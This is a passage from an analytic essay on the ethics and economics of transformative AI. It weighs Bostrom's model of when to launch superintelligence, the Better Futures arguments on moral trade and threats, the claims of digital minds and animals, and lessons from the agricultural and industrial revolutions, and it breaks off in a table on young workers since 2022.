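Bostrom concludes that the refinements change the dates but not the basic result. That is fair when the risk is low or safety work is going well. But for a 50% risk that falls slowly, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about preferences and quality of life that nobody can check. The 97% limit also depends heavily on giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year.

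Safety work may speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. In one of the paper's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready, until the fast progress ends.

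If people could also develop the system sooner, the better choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but would avoid a five-year wait during which about 12% of people now alive would die. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't endorse a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban.

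### Young and old, healthy and ill

Few people have exactly the average 40 years left. The paper has no table by age, but its formula works for any life expectancy. The figures below count only years of life and assume that the risk from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait at 20% risk | At 50% risk | At 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, such as a young adult | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |
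| 40, the world average | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10, such as an old person | None | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| 2, such as a seriously ill person | None | None | None |

Suppose the risk is 50%. If the launch waited 12.7 years to suit the young adult, the old person would have a 28% chance of living to see it, and the ill person would have almost none. A launch today would suit the ill person but expose the young adult to a 50% risk that could have fallen to 13%. Health can matter more than age, since a child with an incurable cancer has the same interest in an early launch as a dying 80-year-old.

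The conflict is probably sharper than it appears in the table. The formula uses a constant risk of death, which gives the young adult a 1.7% chance of dying every year. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the true figure is about 0.07% and stays low for decades, so such a person has little risk of dying while waiting.

The people who control the launch have their own interests. Bostrom points out that if they are never very old or very sick, each new group may have reasons to postpone it again. People who expect profit or glory from the launch are biased toward launching sooner.

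Adding up everyone's years gives each year the same weight, whoever lives it. Prioritarians instead give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues, without quantifying it, that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose, and the ill can't wait. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but their life expectancy is shorter, and on average they have fewer years left in which to wait.

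The argument depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, about seventy years make a full life and living much longer adds little, so only the young have something important to lose and the best launch date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because the illness and loneliness that make old age unattractive now would disappear after a successful launch. The paper cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which means they rated their present lives at 0.92 or higher in QALY terms.

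The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but it doesn't settle what is fair. A woman of 81 can value her next year highly and still think a 15-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 30.

### Who would get the longer lives

The model assumes that a successful launch extends everyone's life. If the treatments were expensive and only one person in ten got them, average life expectancy after the launch would be 176 years, and the model would still justify launching at a risk of up to 77%. But nine people in ten would have faced that risk without living any longer. The prioritarian argument for an early launch would also fail if the poor were among those nine. Bostrom leaves most questions about who gains outside the paper's scope, but this one can reverse its conclusion.

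The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and counts this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of building one. But some survivors could be worse off than dead. Several readers of the paper raised the possibility of permanent servitude to an AI or to the people who control it.

People may be able to live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait at a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to 6.6 years. At a 50% risk, it would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3. The paper considers a more extreme case, in which everyone's risk of death drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old just as the system becomes ready. In the five-year scenario, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The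 paper models the pace of safety work in detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

In reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, as would better cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. But progress on ageing has been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen during the wait. Bostrom thinks that if people could become safe from such dangers, both individually and collectively, even a view based only on their interests would favour a much slower pace.

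### A risk to everyone and the death of most people

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Because the model adds up years of life, it gives the same value to a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. With today's population, the plan would kill about eight billion people for the sake of 250 million, which almost everyone would call monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, because the 250 million could have descendants.

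Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Deliberately killing people may also be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The plan would leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

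The first reply is correct, but the problem also affects the refined models, which often recommend launching at a risk of around 20%. The distinction between killing people and letting them die is plausible for a bystander but helps much less for whoever launches the AI. The appeal to equality is even weaker, because when the gamble makes people equal, it usually does so by killing everyone.

### Future people, other wishes and consent

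One of Bostrom's readers reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to about 1,010, but the risk of extinction falls from 19% to about 6%. Every date in the paper's basic table moves back by at least four years. So a modest concern for people not yet born removes most of the case for hurrying.

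People now alive may also want things that QALYs leave out, such as for their children to flourish, for humanity to continue after them, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that AI could help people understand the world, and that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait longer for AI for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might hurry it for their parents and grandparents. Neither answer addresses the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom accepts that this wish belongs in a separate analysis based on reducing extinction risk, which he originally planned to include in the paper but left out.

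The wider defence is that the paper examines one part of a more complicated ethics. Bostrom doesn't endorse the view as a whole, but thinks it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where more plausible moral theories get more seats. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without accepting it, and several of Bostrom's earlier papers did the same for a view that counts all future people.

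In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's statement about its limited perspective a "deniability clause", which lets its author disown the advice while policymakers act on it. The criticism is partly fair. The calculations are clearly conditional, but the paper also says without any such condition that surgery is the right comparison. But "full speed ahead" is a poor description of a model in which the best choice is often to wait for years.

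Haggstrom also objects that the paper substitutes well-being for what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, launching the AI for their own good would be paternalistic. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper never mentions consent.

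The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient normally decides about their own operation, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom told another critic that analyzing the consequences can inform the decision whoever makes it, and that the process for making it probably won't be ideal or fully legitimate anyway. His reply justifies doing the calculation, but not acting on it without asking the people affected. Even a worldwide vote would probably exclude children, who usually have the most to gain from waiting.

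## Beneficiaries with different values, and animals and digital minds

Almost everyone wants the longer, healthier lives in Bostrom's model, but a worldwide vote would also reveal disagreements that longer lives can't resolve. A hermit and an empire-builder could both live to 1,000 and still want opposite things for the universe. Animals, and perhaps digital minds, would also have a great deal at stake but couldn't vote.

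### A good future that misses most of the value

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future most people would call good could still fall far short of what humanity could have achieved. His test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

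MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of such a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, roughly the top one in ten thousand of the outcomes humanity might reach, scores 1. A future scores below 0.5 if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. Futures above 0.5 count as "mostly great". A score below 0.5 doesn't mean that anyone should flip the coin, since it may be wrong to gamble with other people's lives even when the expected result is better.

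The best feasible future is a much stricter benchmark than today's world or a world without AI. By that standard, the common-sense utopia could score close to zero even if everyone in it were far better off than people are now and felt that nothing was missing. Societies have often failed to notice their own worst features. Many people who lived with slavery, for example, did not think it wrong. A future society might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that AI systems end up in charge. It might also fill the universe with simple pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter more, or make the opposite mistake.

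MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the effects of such mistakes multiply. If a future's value is the product of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1, then a future with 0.9 on every factor scores 0.59 overall. If one factor drops to 0.1, the overall score falls to 0.07. If each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the average future scores about 0.03, and only about one in 1,300 scores above 0.5.

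The model illustrates well how one flaw can spoil a future, but it is weak evidence about how likely that is. Its result depends mostly on the number of factors, which nobody knows. It also treats the factors as independent, though a society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others too. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, objects that the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative. MacAskill takes such futures seriously elsewhere in the series and gives suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness. But he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm.

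### Which moral views are hard to satisfy

The more general argument is about how a moral view adds up value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if few likely futures count as mostly great, and "easygoing" if many do. They conclude that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

| How the view measures value | What could keep a happy future from being mostly great |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Leaving most of the reachable universe unused, or using it in a less than ideal way |
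| Value has a ceiling for the universe as a whole | The same things, because humanity's part is too small to bring the universe near the ceiling |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, with good and bad things measured separately | A tiny amount of suffering |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, with bad things subtracted from good ones first | Very little |

Total utilitarianism belongs in the first row. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value available. A one-in-a-million chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be 20,000 times as valuable as a guaranteed paradise across the Milky Way. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it can seem fanatical.

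A ceiling on value avoids this result but creates others. In the third row, suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star takes the future halfway to the ceiling. One star system full of misery then takes it halfway to an equally deep floor. If people settled all 10²² reachable stars and one went badly, the future would no longer be mostly great. The easygoing view in the fourth row can also be sensitive to small changes. When a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a larger number of happy ones, adding one happy star system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

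These arguments show that it is hard to write a formula by which a very good future is nearly as good as possible. They have less force for people who don't think any formula could rank all possible futures. Someone might hold that a peaceful Earth and a universe full of happy minds are both excellent and that neither is better. For that person, "most of the achievable value" has no definite meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse set such views aside and describe the assumption that any two futures can be ranked as very substantive.

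A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining that a low-scoring future would be barren, because our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Whether the transition benefited anyone depends more on how the future compares with today than on how close it comes to perfection.

### Partial agreement and trade

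People might still reach a small target if they all aimed at it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that they will all aim at it in *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series. Most people now agree that health and wealth are good, but largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can supply them to everyone, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values bliss and someone who values achievement may then want very different lives.

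Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people may choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, or ignore unwelcome advice. Wealth alone may not make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Forethought puts more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who work out what is best and want to bring it about. They could get much of what they want through moral trade, in which people make deals to improve the world by their own standards. For example, one person might start recycling if a neighbour stops dropping litter. Similarly, people with ordinary ambitions could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians took the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly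 everything it hoped for.

An invented example shows when this works. Two groups are to divide a million stars. The Homebodies want good lives around a few stars, so their values are resource-satiable. With x stars, their satisfaction is x/(x + 10), which is 50% at ten stars and 99% at a thousand. The Settlers want as many happy minds as possible, and each extra star is worth as much to them as the last. In the final column, the Preservers, who want people to leave the stars untouched, replace the Homebodies.

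| Outcome | Homebodies | Settlers | Preservers, if they replace the Homebodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers get every star | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Settlers get none | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A fight over everything, with even odds | 50% on average | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Each side gets half | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Settlers get all but 1,000 stars | 99% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last division nearly doubles what both the Homebodies and the Settlers could expect from a fight, although the Homebodies receive only a thousandth of the stars. It leaves the Homebodies one percentage point worse off than an equal division would, so they would want something in return, such as the stars nearest to Earth or an earlier start. The Settlers could easily agree, since they don't care which stars they get or when.

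The Preservers and the Settlers can't make such a deal. Every star that pleases one group disappoints the other, so their scores add up to 100% however they divide the stars. They still have a reason to avoid war. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the stars, each side could expect only 45% from it, compared with 50% from an equal division. Tomasik (2013) made an early version of this argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, writing that groups with different values may do better on average by compromising than by competing for total control. But here compromise only saves the stars that fighting would destroy, and can't give both sides most of what they want.

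Groups that always want more can sometimes find a hybrid good, such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that if two such groups start with equal shares, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets. A larger gain is possible when many people share a weaker concern. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as happy strangers. Acting separately, they all make copies. If they agree to create happy strangers instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

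Each owner would gain even more by secretly making copies while the others kept the agreement, so Forethought thinks governments may have to fund such goods through taxes. The gains also depend on many people holding power, because a dictator would have nobody to trade with. They shrink or vanish if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on each thing they care about, as many people roughly do today.

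### How threats could spoil the trade

A group that knows what another group cares about can also use that knowledge to hurt it. Suppose some Settlers threaten to fill one star system with suffering minds unless the Homebodies hand over 900 of their 1,000 stars. If the Homebodies give in, their satisfaction drops from 99% to 91%. If they refuse and the Settlers carry out the threat, additional pleasant stars can't make up for the suffering, because the Homebodies already have nearly all the good they want. A group whose values take few resources to satisfy can therefore be exploited by a threat that takes few resources to carry out.

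Threats differ from trade because they may leave at least one side worse off than if the other had never existed. People with good values are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried one out. *Convergence and Compromise* considers what the views in the earlier table imply if people spend a small but meaningful share of future resources on carrying out threats. In that case, a mostly great future remains likely only if value has a ceiling, bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling applies, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones. On several other views, the future could be worse than extinction.

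The obvious remedy is a law against extortion, enforced by advanced AI. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to such a law or that it would last. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but admits it has studied the problem little. Researchers publish little about it because discussing it could make threats more likely. This is a large gap in the case for trade, because future contracts that make promises reliable could also make threats reliable.

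Trade could also fail if a majority banned something that only a minority values, or if a few people took power before anyone bargained. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that, in light of these arguments, MacAskill's estimate of the future's value, if humanity survives, rose from less than 1% of the best feasible future to nearly 10%, before settling at 5% to 10%. This is a personal judgement, but it shows that even a defender of moral trade expects it to leave most of the value unrealised.

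### Whether abundance makes agreement easier

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He argues that cooperation would then be a safer way to become much better off than fighting for a bigger share.

Suppose two countries have one unit of wealth each. They can share whatever there is equally, or one can try to seize everything. If the attempt fails, that country is left with half a unit, even if total wealth has grown, and its rival gets the rest. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to well-being, then with no growth an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%. If total wealth first grows a thousandfold, the chance must be above about 92%, because an equal share already brings about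 ten doublings and winning everything adds only one more.

So growth makes peace much more attractive, even though every unit one country gains is still a unit the other loses. But this depends on the assumption about doublings. For a country that values each extra unit as much as the last, the chance needed rises only from 33% to 50%, and further growth would never push it above 50%. Drexler's argument therefore works well for Homebodies but much less well for Settlers. Forethought expects the balance to shift toward Settlers as people grow richer, because people will satisfy their modest wants first and spend the rest on unlimited ones.

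Drexler returned to the idea in a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and added the condition that people must understand the coming abundance in advance. Leaders who still expect to divide a fixed amount of wealth may fight over it before the growth arrives. His argument is about whether people cooperate, not how fairly they share. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that the gains from bargaining tend to follow what each party had at the start, and suggests this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows enormously. But multiplying existing wealth does not help a party that starts with none.

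### Minds that benefit more than people do

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and whose interests might matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that some of these minds could get far more well-being from each unit of resources than any person can. They call such minds super-beneficiaries. The idea goes back to Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gained more from eating people than the people lost.

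Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which such minds could arise. A digital mind needs no food or housing and doesn't age, so it could live well on very little. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. Those months might also be more pleasant. Natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

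The argument doesn't depend on hedonism. On desire theories, a digital mind could have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as that someone press a certain red button at least once. Satisfying such a desire seems to add little to well-being, as with the craving in Parfit's addictive drug example. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a mind could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those desires with few resources in a virtual world. On objective list theories, a digital mind might be better off than any human because it could have deeper friendships and greater knowledge.

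If such minds existed, maximizing total welfare would require people to give them everything, and to die out unless human survival was useful to them. Maximizing average welfare wouldn't avoid this, because replacing a person with a happier mind raises the average too. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can deny any duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may even oppose creating them if they would harm people who already exist. But once super-beneficiaries exist, their lives can go better or worse, so anyone who holds this view has to count them.

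*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper it responds to mixes up two claims: that a single digital mind could benefit more than a person, and that a large number of digital minds could do so together. The paper mentions both possibilities at the start, but the distinction matters because people judge them differently. It is easy to accept that a government should spend more on a city than on a village because more people live there, but much harder to accept that one resident deserves more than a whole village because they enjoy life so much. The argument from numbers is stronger because it requires only that each digital mind matter about as much as a person.

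Both claims assume that computers can have morally important interests. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think they can, because the right kind of computation would be conscious whatever it ran on. But they say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI is conscious. If computers can't have morally important interests, giving resources to digital minds would benefit nobody.

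Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and people got 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. It might also be more than 90% as good as possible for people, given how much wealth digital minds could create. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, people's share would be two million. This is the same bargain as the one between the Homebodies and the Settlers, and it relies on the same reasoning as epsilon-magnanimity. A strict utilitarian would still object that two million galaxies could support an enormous number of happier minds, so the compromise is better understood as a hedge by people who aren't certain that the total view is right.

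### Copies, payments and votes

The bargain would be harder to keep than to make, because digital minds can multiply much faster than people. Suppose a government pays every person on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year, then extends it to a million digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After 13 months there are about as many digital minds as people, and if the total budget stays the same, the payment has fallen to $20,000. A year later it is about $10, which is too little for a person to live on, though it might be enough to keep a digital mind running.

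Elections have the same problem. After those 13 months, digital minds would have about half the votes, and after another year nearly all of them. Anyone who could afford enough computers could create enough voters to win a majority for any cause. To prevent this, a society has to restrict copying, give copies less than a full vote, or pay people more than it pays digital minds. All three look like discrimination if digital minds have the same moral status as people.

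Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for human beings. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates. By the same standard, similar limits on digital minds needn't be prejudiced. The test works better for copying than for favouring people over digital minds that already exist. Most countries spend more on their own citizens than on needier foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have also used loyalty to their own group to justify oppression.

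Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had already turned these concerns into two requirements. Under their population policy, societies would coordinate decisions about which new beings to create, with enough foresight to prevent runaway growth from using up the gains or overwhelming the political system. Societies would also have to prevent "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer. This abuse could happen unseen, entirely inside a computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private machines and then erase its memory of everything except evidence of a crime. This might protect privacy better than a human inspector could, but it would give whoever controlled the inspectors access to every computer.

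People could also design digital minds that want to uphold the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be permissible, because programmers have to give a mind some preferences and might as well choose ones with good results. But designers could also make a mind content with an unfair arrangement. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman accept that consent isn't always enough, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a vast exploited workforce. They would therefore forbid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

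### Animals, who can't bargain

Animals are a more certain case than digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman think dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows are more likely than not to be conscious. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If so, economic growth so far hasn't clearly been a broad benefit once animals are included.

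Moral trade can't help animals directly, because they own nothing and can't make or keep a promise. A theory of justice based on what parties would agree to has the same problem if it gives weight only to those with bargaining power, and Shulman and Bostrom call that approach dangerously close to "might makes right". Forethought observes that many groups of people won better treatment by protesting and striking, but chickens can't organise. Digital minds designed never to complain would be in much the same position.

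Animals gain from a bargain only when someone else cares about them, though sometimes that is enough. Suppose getting all of a country's hens out of cages would cost $1 billion a year, and 50 million people would each pay up to $30 a year for it. No one person's $30 would make a noticeable difference, so each may wait for the others to pay. A yearly tax of $20 on those 50 million people would cover the cost and leave all of them better off by their own standards. Forethought uses an end to factory farming as an example of such a shared moral good. But how much the hens benefit depends on how much people will pay, not on how much the hens suffer.

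When some people care about animals, others also gain a new reason to threaten them. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. A legal ban on cruelty is safer than a series of private deals because it doesn't require Bob to keep giving Alice resources.

Even the Fund, the fairer of the two futures in the earlier example, could be bad for animals. It raises each farmer's income from $3,000 to $12,000 a year, and people who escape poverty usually eat more meat. If the extra meat came from factory farms, the Fund would leave no person worse off but would create many more animals with miserable lives. AI might prevent this by making good substitutes cheaper than meat, but the animals would have no say in whether farmers and office workers chose the substitutes.

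## Past transitions led by people as a benchmark

The agricultural revolution, which brought farm animals into existence, and the industrial revolution are the two past transitions used to define how large a change transformative AI would be. Many people who lived through these transitions were worse off for the rest of their lives, but a graph that covers centuries can't show what happened to them. Muehlhauser's charts show large gains after the industrial revolution, which may make it seem natural to ask AI to do at least as well as these human-led transitions did.

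### The first farmers

Adult height depends on genes, but also on food and illness in childhood. In 2022 the anthropologist Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans to separate genetic effects from those of childhood conditions. Relative to what their genes predicted, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. By the Iron Age, thousands of years later, Europeans had regained most of the difference. The early farmers' shortfall is only just statistically significant, and it weakens after allowing for their different ancestry.

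The evidence on lifespan is harder to interpret. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19 after people took up maize farming. Such estimates rely on the ages of skeletons in a cemetery. When people have more children, more children end up in the cemetery, even if each child is as likely to survive as before. Farmers did have more children, so part of the estimated drop may reflect more births rather than shorter lives.

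*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay that takes a dark view of both revolutions, estimates that the period of worse health and shorter lives lasted around ten thousand years. The European bones suggest a shorter period. But life expectancy in farming societies was still only about 30 in 1800, within the range anthropologists have found among modern hunter-gatherers. Farming fed far more people and made a few very powerful, but for most of its history it did little to lengthen people's lives.

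It is also a stretch to say that people "led" this transition. They made all the decisions, but as a reader of the essay pointed out, nobody planned the result.

### Britain between 1780 and 1840

Britain's industrial revolution left much better records. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so by 1900 wages had nearly caught up. Allen called the first period, which was long enough to span a whole working life, "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

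Other historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark used different prices and found that wages began to rise decades earlier, though Allen rechecked the prices and stayed close to the pessimistic view. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, blames poor harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars for slow wage growth. It also puts productivity growth below 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, or at most 27% over sixty years, while Allen's 46% implies about 0.6% a year. If ITIF is right, owners had less to keep from their workers than Allen thought. That is a good reason not to blame machines for every bad year, but some workers can lose heavily even when the average barely changes.

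Hand weavers had some of the worst losses. Their weekly pay fell from about 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine, a drop of 59% before adjusting for prices. Factory workers earned a steady 120 or so. Power looms were only part of the cause of the weavers' losses. Britain still had more than ten hand looms for every power loom in 1820, and newcomers had crowded into a trade that was easy to learn. But the spread of power looms ended any hope of recovery. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day to survive in the mid-19th century.

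Industrial towns were also deadly. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported an average age at death of 17 for Manchester labourers and their families, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. These figures exaggerate the gap because Manchester had many young families, which lowered the average age at death, but the towns were certainly less healthy.

### What spread the gains

Economists distinguish two effects of new machines. Displacement occurs when a machine takes over a task, as the power loom did. Reinstatement occurs when technology creates new tasks for people, such as repairing engines or connecting telephone calls. According to the IMF, reinstatement grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century and pushed wages up.

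The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on politics. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, an interview with Viswanath, Johnson said that in the 1840s, 120 years after industrialisation began, children as young as six were still pushing coal carts underground. Acemoglu blamed machines that replaced workers instead of making them more productive, and a political system in which unions were illegal and few people could vote. Later, in the United States, strong unions accepted new machines but insisted that employers train workers to use them.

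Allen's explanation relies less on politics. In his account, owners reinvested their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for the demand for workers to catch up. The timing favours Allen, since wages began to rise in the 1840s and most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Acemoglu and Johnson are more convincing about health. Higher wages couldn't buy a family clean water in a city without sewers, and building sewers required public money and new laws.

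### People outside Britain

British wages are a poor guide to how the industrial revolution affected everyone else. The mills needed cotton, and by the 1850s enslaved people in the United States were growing most of it. Their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. They suffered some of the worst harms of industrialisation, and none of them could bargain for a share of the gains.

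India made roughly a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 2% in 1900. Cheap British cloth benefited Indians who bought it but was a disaster for many Indian spinners and weavers. A Lancashire weaver's children could at least look for work in a factory nearby, and the profits of British industry eventually helped pay for British schools and sewers. India had few such factories and no control over its trade policy. Average income in India barely grew between 1820 and 1950, so the pause that lasted sixty years in Britain lasted more than twice as long there.

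Both countries are now far richer and healthier than they were in 1750. But a benchmark based on Britain alone would repeat the mistake of leaving out the farmers in the Boom and the Fund.

### Whether "normal technology" is reassuring

This history is central to a debate about how to think about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades and to remain a tool that people control, a view many readers find comforting.

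*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that if AI is like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, we should expect it to harm most of the people it affects first. Good early results prove little, because farming first brought more food, and factories first brought jobs and cheap goods. The harmful period was about a hundred times shorter for industry than for farming, so AI's might be shorter still, but it could also be much worse while it lasted. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, even if superintelligence exists in 2040 and the future looks moderately good, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful for a time.

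Some inventions, such as vaccines, sanitation and washing machines, helped almost everyone at once because, according to the essay, they are directly good for the people who use them. Technologies that change how people produce things or coordinate tend to give more to those who already have power. AI could do both. A system that diagnoses malaria would help people directly, as a vaccine does, while one that replaces a call centre would change how work is done, more as the power loom did.

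Two revolutions are too few for a reliable forecast. The essay adds three more transformations, including writing and iron, but ChatGPT supplied both the list and the case against each one, in response to what the essay admits was a leading question. The essay also claims that over a third of Britons worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high, since most manufacturing still took place in homes and small workshops. Even so, two well-documented cases are enough to refute the idea that people who live through a technological revolution can count on gaining from it.

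In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring some of the same problems as earlier technologies, such as inequality. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their strongest argument is that AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, not when a laboratory invents it, so there are many chances to change the outcome. Britain, for example, could have legalised unions and built sewers decades earlier with the same machines.

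Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform. The paper criticises both people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. It argues that resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt, is the most neglected defence.

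Slow change is reassuring only to the extent that someone uses the time it provides. Hand weaving declined over about forty years. Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and Parliament refused. The slow pace may even have made things worse, because the trade kept attracting newcomers after its prospects had collapsed. Critics such as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reject the comparison with earlier technologies altogether and suggest it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

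### Young workers since 2022

Economists can already look for the losers in the present transition. Most start by rating how much of each occupation's work a language model could do, which they call the occupation's exposure to AI. They then compare occupations with high and low exposure before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows results for young workers from two large studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) and *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026).

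| | United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | France (Bergeaud and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month | Administrative records of hiring and departures |
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 |
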